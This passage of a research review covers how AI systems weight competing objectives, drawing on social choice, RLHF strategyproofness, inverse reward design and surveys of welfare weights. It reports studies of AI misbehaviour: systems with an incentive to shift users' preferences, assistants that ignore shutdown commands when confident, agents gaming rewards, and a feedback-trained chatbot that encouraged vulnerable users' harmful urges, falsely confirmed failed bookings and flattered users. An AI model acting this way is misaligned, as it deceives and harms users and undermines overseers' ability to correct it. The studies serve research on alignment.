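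An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without this restriction. Instead of using scores, it looks for a policy that no permitted rival would beat in more than half of comparisons. That policy may have to choose at random among several answers. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (Weng, 2017) explains that pairwise preferences can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Each option then loses to another, but some random mixture of them is always unbeaten.

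These results cover worst cases and don't measure how much utility any actual chatbot loses. They also assume that the goal is high average utility, which requires comparing one person's gain with another's. A designer who rejects such comparisons has less reason to object to the Borda count.

### Strategic answers

People who know how a system combines their answers may have a reason to lie. In the town with three plans, the Borda count chooses Y although 60 per cent of residents prefer X. If those residents all claim to prefer V to Y, Y's average drops from 70 to 40 per cent, V's rises to 50, and X wins with 60.

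A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. According to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, any strategyproof voting rule that picks a single winner from at least three possible winners must always follow the same person's preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to training in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They show that under an existing method for combining diverse preferences, one person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody cares about. But a strategyproof method can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare, where k is the number of people.

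They propose a compromise based on medians. Suppose five residents put weights of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 on health. The mean is 0.58, so a council that uses the mean builds X. The resident at 0.2 prefers Y and can get it by claiming a weight of 0, which lowers the mean to 0.54. The same lie would leave the median at 0.6. The method estimates each person's weights separately, takes the median for each feature of the outcome, and allows for error in the estimates. As people answer more questions, the gain from lying shrinks towards zero, and with enough people and answers the policy approaches the best one.

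This guarantee holds only if policies can adjust each feature independently. Objectives that compete for one budget violate this condition, so the guarantee does not cover the cases where weights matter most. The median also does not reflect how far the people on either side are from it.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a lottery instead. For each question, the system draws one person at random and does what that person would choose. A lie affects the result only when the lottery draws the liar, who then gets a worse answer, so honesty is always the best strategy. The worst-case loss of welfare has no limit, because the lottery usually follows a majority with a mild preference even when a few people strongly prefer the opposite. But in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems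 and chatbot answers, they found that the lottery lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare.

They also prove that ordinary pooled training has the same average effect as a lottery among the people who label the data. Pooled training is strategyproof when those people choose consistently. This is compatible with the Borda example because the two results describe different uses of the reward model. In the lottery result, the system picks between two answers with the probabilities it learned, so if 60 per cent of people prefer an answer, the system gives it about 60 per cent of the time. In the Borda example, the system always gives the option with the highest score, which makes it worthwhile to lie to change the order of the options.

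The lottery also makes a value choice visible, because designers must set each person's chance of selection before anyone answers. Ordinary training hides this choice by letting the chances depend on who happens to join the labelling pool. Learning the weights on objectives therefore still requires fixed weights on people. In the chatbot data from 2,387 people, pooled training left some of them worse off than random choice between answers would have. Designers can prevent this by setting a minimum welfare for each person, if some policy can meet all the minimums. The calculation then adds weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum, which lowers average welfare.

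Another option is to pay people for honest feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that encourage truthful opinions even when there is no correct answer to check them against. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications, and their own guarantees apply to comparisons that developers collect in advance. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies the harder case of feedback that keeps arriving from several workers, any of whom may lie to gain influence or money.

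### Preferences that the system can change

In Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, families changed the government's best choice by building houses first. A system that learns from feedback can also act first, by changing the people who give the feedback. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whose preferences should count in that case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

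In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now rates such content at −100, but would rate it at +100 once converted. Suppose showing him nothing scores 0 and the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, which they call "real-time reward". Converting him then scores −100 over one step, 0 over two steps and +100 over three, so any system that plans at least three steps ahead does best by converting him. A system that keeps learning its weights after deployment has this objective, and recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have roughly the same one.

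Fixing the preferences at the start does not solve the problem. Under "initial reward", the system judges everything by the preferences Bob had when training began, much as a frozen reward model does. If Bob starts out sceptical, the system leaves him alone. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy content and draws him back in if he begins to lose interest. Retraining the reward model from time to time may not help, because by then Bob may ask for more of the same content. Fixed preferences can even create an incentive to change the person. Another user, Derek, wants to become a poet, although he would dislike being one. A system that serves his original wish makes him a poet and keeps him one despite his dislike.

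Carroll and colleagues compare these two objectives with six others.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards any influence that makes the person easier to please |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still favour influence |
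| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, as long as preferences develop as they would have without the system | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no regard for later steps | Makes the system less capable, and can still favour influence |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that designers consider correct | Requires designers to decide which version is correct |
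| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of the person, none of whom may do worse than without the system | May allow nothing except doing nothing |

Limiting how far ahead a system plans has mixed effects. A system that plans only one step ahead cannot benefit from converting Bob, but it may show him clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. A system that plans further ahead takes that loss into account, which discourages clickbait, but it also has more time to benefit from slow forms of influence.

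Which influence is acceptable cannot be determined from the ratings alone. If the story were about a tutor who gets a reluctant pupil to enjoy mathematics, the influence would look welcome even though the ratings were the same. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either restrict a system to changes that every version of a person would accept, which may leave it doing very little, or judge for themselves which kinds of influence are legitimate. Their analysis already assumes that the system knows exactly how preferences change, so better data would not remove the dilemma. The examples prove that incentives to influence people's preferences can exist, and experiments with language models have since tested whether training leads models to act on them.

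### Stated weights as evidence

Designers can also state weights that the system treats as evidence about the true ones, an approach between obeying fixed weights and learning everything from feedback. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that designers choose weights with particular situations in mind, so the weights are informative about those situations and may mean little in others.

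Their example is a robot whose designer expects only dirt and grass. The designer rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. After deployment it meets lava. The stated weights do not penalise lava, so a robot that takes them literally may drive straight in. The proposed method instead asks how likely the designer would have been to state these weights if the true weights were something else. It assumes that

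P(stated weights, given true weights) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β now measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible set of true weights. Since the training area had no lava, a heavy penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour there as no penalty, and the stated weights give no reason to prefer one over the other. The robot then plans for the worst case among the plausible weights and avoids the lava.

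Applied to the town, the method would treat a stated health weight of 0.7 as a sign that the council wanted X rather than Y, a choice that any weight above 4/7 produces. If the council makes no mistakes and all weights are equally likely beforehand, the system can infer only that the true weight lies between 0.57 and 1. The choice between the clinic and the bridge depends on whether the weight is above 2/3, so the system has a reason to ask. Suppose the council then states a weight of 0.6 for that choice, which selects the bridge. The two stated weights conflict if taken literally, but as evidence they place the true weight between 0.57 and 0.67. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) develops this idea, letting designers state a separate reward for each environment and combining them into an estimate of a single true reward.

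Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on simulated maps with lava on 5 per cent of the squares. A robot using it entered lava less often than one that followed the stated weights literally, even when its sensors had no category for lava. All versions did worse when the designer attached weights to the outputs of a classifier that had labels only for the familiar terrains, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

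The method's caution has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method also requires the true weights to be among those the robot considers. It can therefore help with an objective that designers forgot to penalise, but not with one the robot cannot represent. The objectives that make every reweighting fail in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem may be of either kind.

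Assistance games extend the approach from stated weights to everything a person does. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a person and an assistant act to maximise the same reward. The person knows the reward and the assistant has to infer it, so corrections, requests and attempts to switch the assistant off all count as evidence of the reward. Earlier studies mostly used simple grid worlds with at most about ten possible rewards, while *AssistanceZero* handles about 10⁴⁰⁰.

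The main benefit is that uncertainty gives the assistant a reason to accept correction, as *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows. Suppose an assistant estimates that its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the assistant waits, and the person allows good plans and stops bad ones, the average rises to 6. Waiting is better as long as the person decides wrongly less than 40 per cent of the time.

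The main objection is that an assistant may be confident and wrong. If it puts the chance that its plan is good at 99 per cent, waiting for a person's decision makes sense only if that person errs less than 1 per cent of the time. If the assistant thinks the person errs more often, it will treat an attempt to switch it off as a probable mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives cases in which a programmer's error, such as a wrong sign in the reward, leads an assistant to ignore a shutdown command. A system that treats feedback as evidence corrects its weights only as well as its model of people allows, and designers fix that model in advance.

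Both methods also assume that there are true weights to find. In the town where 60 per cent of residents care only about health and 40 per cent only about roads, better inference would find a health weight of 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, but the council would still have to decide how to combine them.

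## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents and language models

Researchers can train the same agent under different weights and compare how it behaves, which is rarely possible with a town's budget. Most of these experiments take place before deployment or simulate it, and few directly compare fixed weights with learned ones. They usually test a single step, such as whether designers can turn a known goal into numbers, or whether a model's behaviour follows the weights a user asks for.

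### Setting weights by hand

According to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), all eight research teams that described how they designed rewards for driving agents had written a weighted sum and adjusted it by hand until the agent drove acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning each spend an hour adjusting rewards by hand. The task was set in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal is to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

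A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry, and 0 otherwise, would have expressed the goal exactly. But 97 per cent of participants rewarded or punished something else as well, and 53 per cent submitted rewards that led to the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. These numbers seem reasonable as judgements of each state, but an agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 at almost every step, while one that sets out on the longest walk to the food (nine steps) has only a 39 per cent chance of arriving without becoming thirsty. The best policy under this reward is therefore to stay and drink forever. Booth and colleagues found that most participants judged how good each state was and forgot that the agent adds up rewards over time.

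Participants also tuned their reward functions to one learning algorithm, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. Of the 22 people who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded one that did much better under some standard algorithm. One of them rejected a reward function with which a standard algorithm kept the agent from hunger for 138,092 of a million steps, and submitted one with which the same algorithm did so for 1,031. In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions under two settings that differed only in how heavily future rewards counted. The two rankings had a correlation of just 0.07. Booth and colleagues used one small grid, and they judged participants' reward functions with standard algorithms even when participants had chosen others.

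Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) later used a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. The practitioners tried to match the preferences of an expert who had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. All 11 could see the total that their weights gave each clip. Six also saw an alignment score, which, ignoring ties, is the share of pairs that the weights rank as the expert did minus the share they rank the opposite way. For example, weights that match the expert's ranking on 12 of 15 pairs score 0.6.

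Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63 per cent of trials for the group with the score, compared with 20 per cent for the five people without it. The spread of results in the second group implies that one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four's almost never. Every agent used the same learning algorithm, so the study does not check for overfitting, but it confirms that experts struggle to set weights unaided. Even experts with the score changed their weights 44 times on average.

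In one of the few studies to test learned weights against weights set by hand, Muslimani and colleagues then had a program fit the eight weights to the expert's 148 comparisons. The standard fitting method led to successful landings in 50 per cent of trials and a new method in 70 per cent. The new method clearly beat the people without the alignment score but not the people with it. The simulation's built-in reward succeeded every time, so good weights existed, but neither approach found them reliably. The program also had more information, since it used all 148 pairs and the participants watched only 15. Both sets of weights were ready before any deployment and followed a single person's judgement, so the study provides no evidence about drift or disagreement.

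The same paper contains an example of a hidden value choice in learned weights. The researchers marked the faster lap in each of 1,429 pairs of recorded laps from the racing game Gran Turismo 7. With all other weights held fixed, the standard method learned from these comparisons a weight of 0.5 on progress along the track, and the new method learned 7.0. The feedback was the same, so this fourteenfold difference came from a technical setting, namely how each method treats comparisons that the reward cannot explain. Such comparisons pull the weight back strongly under the standard method, while the new method limits their influence. The resulting agents averaged laps of 278 and 271 seconds, respectively.

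Language models can now do the trial and error themselves by writing a reward as code, training an agent on it, reviewing the results and revising the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such systems and finds that later rounds bring little improvement, probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and the revisions mainly adjust the weights. Agents can also game rewards written this way. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examines rewards that two systems wrote for 20 tasks with robotic hands. Agents earned a high reward while failing the task with 10.4 per cent of one system's rewards and 4.7 per cent of the other's. A further 21.2 and 12.6 per cent, respectively, gave no useful signal.

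Benchmarks for these systems also use fixed, human-written rewards. On two tasks in which a simulated humanoid is meant to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and raters found all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much. In another task, a robot that scratched a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

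People watching the robots would catch only some of these failures. *A Bird's-Eye View* used only two raters, both of whom also worked on the paper. Their judgements of whether a robot had completed its task matched the benchmark well for simple manipulation (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly for the care robots (0.36), where success depends partly on forces that a video does not show. Weights learned from such ratings would be too low for anything the raters could not see.

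### Weights that change during training

Weights can also change while a model trains, without anyone giving feedback. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained language models to solve mathematics problems with three objectives: a correct answer, a short answer and clear step-by-step reasoning. Simple rules scored each answer 0 or 1 on each objective. The researchers wanted to reach trade-offs that cannot be reached by maximizing any fixed weighted sum, and to stop spending effort on objectives a model had already mastered.

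Their main method starts with equal weights. At each step, the program works out the gradient for every objective, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that would raise that objective fastest. It then calculates a number Iᵢ for objective i, which is large if the gradient is large and points the same way as the gradients of the other objectives. The new weights are

new wᵢ ∝ wᵢ × exp(ηIᵢ/μ)

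where η sets the size of the step and μ dampens it, and the program rescales the weights to sum to 1. If three weights start equal and ηI/μ is 0.2, 0.1 and 0, they become 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. An objective gains weight when the model still has much to learn about it, or when learning it also helps with the others.

Lu and colleagues compared this method with three sets of fixed weights, using three training algorithms. Each entry below gives the share of correct answers, the average length in tokens (words or parts of words) and the share of answers with clear reasoning.

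| Training algorithm | Fixed: half the weight on accuracy | Fixed: equal weights | Fixed: three-quarters on brevity and clarity | Adjusted during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6% / 831 / 94.8% | 83.0% / 861 / 96.0% | 83.5% / 842 / 95.0% | 83.6% / 650 / 98.0% |
| REINFORCE | 76.4% / 1,375 / 83.0% | 76.0% / 1,336 / 85.0% | 75.5% / 1,361 / 82.5% | 80.2% / 1,202 / 86.8% |
| RLOO | 81.5% / 1,100 / 90.5% | 82.0% / 847 / 93.7% | 83.0% / 824 / 94.0% | 82.0% / 701 / 98.0% |

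Training with the changing weights produced the shortest and clearest answers in every row and took about 63 steps on average instead of 70. Under RLOO, though, one fixed setting was more accurate. The comparison included only three fixed settings, so other fixed weights might have done as well.

Of the three fixed weightings under RLOO, the one with the most weight on accuracy produced the least accurate and longest answers. The differences in accuracy are small and may be noise, but doubling the weight on accuracy clearly did not make the answers much more accurate.

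This update does not take anyone's values into account. The weight on brevity fell to about 0.2 because the models quickly learned to write shorter answers, and it would have fallen in the same way if every user had cared about brevity above all. As with Rogoff's central banker, the weights that produce a good result need not match anyone's own weights. The study is therefore relevant to how to optimise several objectives, but hardly at all to whose preferences should count.

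A second method in the same paper starts with weights that a person specifies and keeps them fixed. It multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is higher when the latest version of the model reaches a combination of scores that no earlier version matched. The results were mixed. With REINFORCE and half the weight on accuracy, all three scores improved, but with GRPO and equal weights, accuracy fell from 83.2 to 82.5 per cent while clarity rose.

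Neither method helped much when the objectives really conflicted. For two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter answers were consistently less accurate. In such cases a designer or user has to supply weights to decide which objective should come first, and Lu and colleagues leave open how to make that decision.

### Choosing the weights after training

Letting users supply the weights only works if the model responds to them. *One Model for All* (2026) distinguishes models that developers have aligned with one fixed average preference from controllable models, whose behaviour changes systematically with a user's stated preferences. Recent experiments have measured how closely behaviour follows the stated weights.

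Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, trained a separate model for each of several weights on helpfulness, with the rest of the weight on a second objective. They first asked whether developers could predict which objectives need a choice of weights. One measure is the conflict rate, the share of answer pairs in which the better answer on one objective is the worse answer on the other. The second is whether, before this training, a model's more helpful answers also tend to score higher on the second objective.

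Both measures worked on a dataset that people had scored. Helpfulness and correctness conflicted in only 2.7 per cent of pairs, and training improved both at every weight. Users gain little from being able to adjust the weights of two such objectives. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77.4 per cent of pairs. With the main training settings, no weight improved both, so users would have to choose between them.

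The predictions failed on a second dataset, which GPT-4 had scored. Honesty, truthfulness and following instructions conflicted with helpfulness in fewer than 20 per cent of pairs, yet training lowered the score on these objectives at every weight. The trained models had begun to write answers of up to about 970 words, full of repeated phrases. When Tsoi and Dönmez used the same models but blocked repetition, the answers became less than half as long and the scores on both objectives rose. At least part of the apparent conflict therefore came from a setting that controls how a model picks its next word. It remains unclear whether the objectives are compatible, because the same AI judge scored the answers in both conditions, and its tendency to give repetitive answers lower scores may explain some of the change.

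Training a model for every weight a user might request would take a lot of compute, so Tsoi and Dönmez tested two shortcuts on helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained models at weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, then tested the shortcuts at weights in between. The first shortcut uses the trained model with the nearest weight. The second, merging, averages the parameters of the two neighbouring models, so for a weight of 0.3 it produces a model halfway between those trained at 0.2 and 0.4. They compared the results with models trained directly at the requested weights.

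Merging came about twice as close on harmlessness and about equally close on helpfulness. But the merged model still differed measurably from the directly trained one in five of ten comparisons, and at a weight of 0.9 it was far off on helpfulness. The nearest model differed measurably in eight of ten. Putting more weight on helpfulness generally made answers more helpful and less harmless, but the weight didn't reliably predict by how much, and Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that a weight is "not a promise". They trained each model only once, used older models with 7 billion parameters and relied on AI judges throughout.

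Other methods combine objectives while generating text. *Which Preferences to Train On?* describes a method called MOD, which trains one model per objective and mixes their predictions of the next word in proportion to the user's weights. The method in *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) requires no training. It gives a single model a separate instruction for each objective, such as "use concise language", and compares the model's predictions with and without that instruction. The difference indicates how well each possible next word serves the objective. The method then combines these differences using the user's weights.

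MATO also changes the weights as the answer grows. If R is the running total of an objective's signal so far, the weight on that objective becomes proportional to

user's weight × exp(−R/τ)

where τ determines how closely the system keeps to the user's weights. Suppose a user asks for equal weights on expertise and accessibility, τ is 1, and the answer so far has earned 1 for expertise and 0 for accessibility. The weights for the next word are then 0.27 and 0.73. The system departs from the requested weights at each word in order to balance the whole answer. This favours whichever objective is doing worst, and developers decide how strongly when they set τ.

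Luo and colleagues varied the weight between helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2 and tested how well several methods responded. Stating the weights in the prompt produced good answers, but the results were similar to one another and hardly reflected the weights. Methods that trained models in advance produced an even spread of trade-offs but lower scores, and some of their models earned high scores from the AI judges with answers that meant little. MATO scored high and had a better spread than the other methods that needed no training.

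In a test with four preferences, AI judges found that one of the models satisfied all four in 75 per cent of answers with MATO, 70 per cent with a plain prompt that stated the preferences, and 43 per cent when they weren't mentioned. Most of the gain therefore came from telling the model what the user wanted. MATO took 0.16 seconds per token, about three times as long as a model trained in advance with reinforcement learning, but that model took 144 hours to train.

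In all these experiments the researchers supplied the weights, so none tested whether real users can say what they want or would be satisfied with the results. Tsoi and Dönmez point out the risk that a user given a dial between helpfulness and harmlessness could turn it towards less safe answers.

### Training on users' ratings

Developers can avoid asking for weights by training a deployed model on its users' ratings. A thumbs-up combines everything the user noticed about an answer, such as its accuracy, its tone and whether it was welcome. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this process in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* to test whether models would act on the kind of incentive in the story of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

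Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated the answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to give more answers like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated ones, then used the updated chatbot in the next round. The weights were therefore learned from simulated users after a simulated deployment.

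In the first of four settings, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and gave it good ratings if it encouraged them. In the second, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they could not see the error. In the third, they asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth they asked political questions. At first, the chatbot almost always behaved well, except in response to some requests for advice. Within a few rounds, it encouraged the harmful urges, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers when giving advice and agreed with extreme political views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

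Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to identify them from their descriptions and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else sound advice. It did so because sound advice pleased only 98 users in 100, and it could please the other two only by treating them differently. Training on ratings pooled from all users can therefore harm a small group without lowering the average rating.

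Two safeguards had limited success. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. The chatbot's scores on standard safety tests improved, but its harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when the examples made up 75 per cent of the data. The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions was consistently the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

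The damage was also hard to detect. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) often gave the same results before and after training. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the scores did not change. Those tests contain few conversations with the kind of user the chatbot had learned to treat differently.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied whether real people reward agreeable answers. They first gave 11 widely used models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51 per cent of cases on average.

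Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to an agreeable chatbot felt 25 per cent more in the right than those who talked to a critical one, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts.

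Participants also rated the agreeable answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality across the experiments. They trusted the agreeable models more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to them. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not make it less persuasive.

A reward model trained on these ratings would put a positive weight on agreement, and the raters would not realize they were trading anything away. Some of that weight would be legitimate, because people may reasonably want a kind answer, but the ratings do not distinguish that wish from the pleasure of being told they were right. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, so their study shows the direction in which such feedback would push a model, but not how far. The study also compared endorsement only with disapproval, because participants tended to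 read neutral answers as approval.

### What simulated users can show

Simulated users can show that a training method will find a weakness in the feedback if one exists, but not how common the weakness is, because the researchers put it there. In the advice setting, for instance, users who took the harmful action went on to have a good experience, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They respond that the result with 2 per cent of users requires only a small minority to give such ratings. They also argue that repeatedly releasing a changing chatbot to real users would be expensive, and possibly unethical in settings like therapy. They cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human evaluators' feedback led models to mislead the evaluators about factual questions and computer code.

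The experiment partly compares fixed and learned weights. The original chatbot, which stands in for a frozen system, behaved far better than the versions that kept learning from ratings. But Williams and colleagues did not train another copy for equally long on a fixed reward, so some of the harm could come from optimising any imperfect score for longer. They expect paid annotators to be vulnerable to gaming too, though less so than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer.

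Simulated ratings also cover only what happens before the conversation ends. A real traveller would discover at the airport that the ticket did not exist, so a rating collected a week later would penalise the false confirmation that an immediate rating rewards. Delayed ratings might not help with flattery, since someone flattered into not apologising to a friend may never learn what an apology would have achieved. Neither Williams and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues asked people to rate the advice again after seeing its results.

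## Surveys and laboratory studies that ask people for their weights

One way to get either fixed or learned weights is to ask people. Economists have done this with real money, and the charity evaluator GiveWell has paid for surveys of people in poverty. In these studies, most people favour those who have less, but the size of the weight depends heavily on the question, and some people refuse to give one.

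### Moving money between strangers

In *Who Should Get Money?*, Capozza and Srinivasan (2024) measured the welfare weights of 3,957 Americans in an online experiment. Each participant saw six pairs of people and their after-tax incomes, which ranged from $8,000 to $500,000. In the basic version, both people in a pair had $1,500 from the researchers, and the participant chose between two ways of moving some of it from the richer person to the poorer one.

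One option always moved $500 from the richer person to the poorer person. In the first choice, the other option moved $1,000. A participant who preferred the larger transfer next saw one that took more and passed on less, while a participant who rejected it saw one that took less and passed on more. After four choices, the researchers could estimate which transfer the participant would find exactly as good as the $500 one. Suppose that transfer takes $1,375 and gives $625. It costs the richer person another $875 and brings the poorer person another $125, so the participant values a dollar for the richer person at 125/875, or one-seventh, of a dollar for the poorer one.

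The researchers promised to carry out one choice made by one randomly drawn participant. The money was real, but any one participant's choices were very unlikely to determine where it went.

Capozza and Srinivasan summarise the answers by assuming that the weight on a person with income c is proportional to cᵛ. If v is 0, a dollar counts the same whoever receives it, and the more negative v is, the more the weights favour the poor. Their overall estimate is −0.34, which means that a person with twice the income of another gets 0.79 times the poorer person's weight. (The paper's text gives 0.66, apparently by taking 34 per cent off for a 100 per cent rise in income.) Participants saw incomes after taxes and benefits, so a negative v means they wanted more redistribution than the United States already has. About 65 per cent of them gave weights that favoured the poor. Republicans and people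 with above-median incomes favoured the poor less, though Republicans still favoured them on average.

Capozza and Srinivasan use a range of −0.3 to −0.6 for comparisons with other weights. They say this range is 3 to 6 times as progressive as the weights implied by the tax schedule, and 1.1 to 2.2 times as progressive as those implied by transfer policies. The first two rows below follow from these ratios.

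| Source of the weights | v | Weight on someone with twice the income |
|---|---|---|
| US income tax schedule | about −0.1 | 0.93 |
| US transfer policies | about −0.27 | 0.83 |
| Participants | −0.3 to −0.6 | 0.81 to 0.66 |
| Common assumption in research on optimal taxes | −1 | 0.50 |

On this evidence, economists who assume weights in advance favour the poor more than the public does, and politicians favour them less. The order of the rows is less certain than it looks, because the eight versions of the experiment gave estimates from −0.07 to −0.76, and four of these fell outside the range in the table.

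Some of the variation comes from the method's arithmetic. Each participant's six pairs had one person in common, and the estimate was −0.37 when that person earned $70,000 but −0.10 when that person earned $500,000. The method caps the ratio between any two weights, so comparing everyone with a very rich person forces the other weights closer together. Even a participant who always chose the most redistributive option would have scored only −0.57 in the $500,000 version, compared with −2.25 in the $70,000 version. Other differences came from how participants responded. When the researchers described the same final payments as gains for both people instead of a loss for one, the estimate moved from −0.37 to −0.51. It was −0.53 when the money was real and −0.76 when it was imaginary.

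A government that set its welfare weights by survey could therefore get almost equal weights or strongly progressive ones, depending on details that few citizens would recognise as value choices. The answers are still somewhat informative. People whose weights favoured the poor more strongly also tended to support more government redistribution (the correlation was 0.37 in absolute value), and the weights predicted that support about as well as party affiliation did.

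Each person in the experiment answered the questions only once. Capozza and Srinivasan (2025) registered a new experiment, *Social Marginal Welfare Weights 2*, to test whether people's weights are stable over time. The registry still listed it as in development in August 2025. Their plan, also titled *Who Should Get Money?* (2025), is to ask 2,000 Americans the same questions twice, four weeks apart. They also plan to vary the first choice at random to see whether people's answers stay close to it.

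### When choosing changes what is chosen

All of this assumes that people's choices reveal what they would want a government to do. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, dispute this assumption and cite Capozza and Srinivasan's work as an example of it. They borrow the case of Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. Norma would love to have all of it, but she hates being responsible for leaving her friend with nothing.

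Suppose the sum is $100, and the guilt of taking everything is as bad for Norma as losing $60. Taking everything is worth $40 to her and an equal split is worth $50, so she splits the money. If someone else handed her the $100, she would feel no guilt and be better off than if she had made either choice. Asking whether she would like someone else to decide in her favour doesn't reveal this, because saying yes would make her responsible again. She would choose an equal split each time, so a planner who copied her choices would give her $50 when she would rather be given $100.

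Bernheim and colleagues tested the idea online with three tasks. Participants divided money with a partner, chose whether to do so or quietly opt out, or had a computer pick the division. They also reported the feelings they expected from each option. The researchers used the participants' choices to estimate how much each feeling mattered, then put a dollar value on the same division under different circumstances. Participants were better off with a given division when the computer had picked it without revealing the alternative. The difference was greater for unequal divisions, so choices overstated how much people gained from equal ones. This overstatement can be large enough to reverse which division a person would rather be given.

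The objection is weaker against most of Capozza and Srinivasan's experiment, because participants could not keep any of the money and had less to feel guilty about. But taking $1,000 from a stranger may still feel bad even when the taker gains nothing, which would explain why participants redistributed more when the same payments were described as gains.

How much this matters depends on what the weights are for. Norma's guilt distorts the measurement if a planner wants to make her as well off as possible. But if the planner is asking citizens what would be fair, much as in a vote, their unwillingness to be responsible for an unfair result may be part of the answer. Capozza and Srinivasan's participants were more like these citizens than like Norma.

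### How the question shapes the weight

Layard and Oparina had British respondents set the weights directly, using a dial for each one-point rise in life satisfaction. Afterwards, 21 per cent said the questions made no sense at all.

Layard and Oparina summarise the weights with a number, α, which is 0 if a one-point gain matters equally for everyone and higher if it matters more for the less satisfied. The median estimate was 0.48 overall, but it varied with how much sense the questions made to respondents. It was 0.61 for people to whom they made complete sense and −0.10 for those to whom they made no sense. Many in that last group gave every step the same value.

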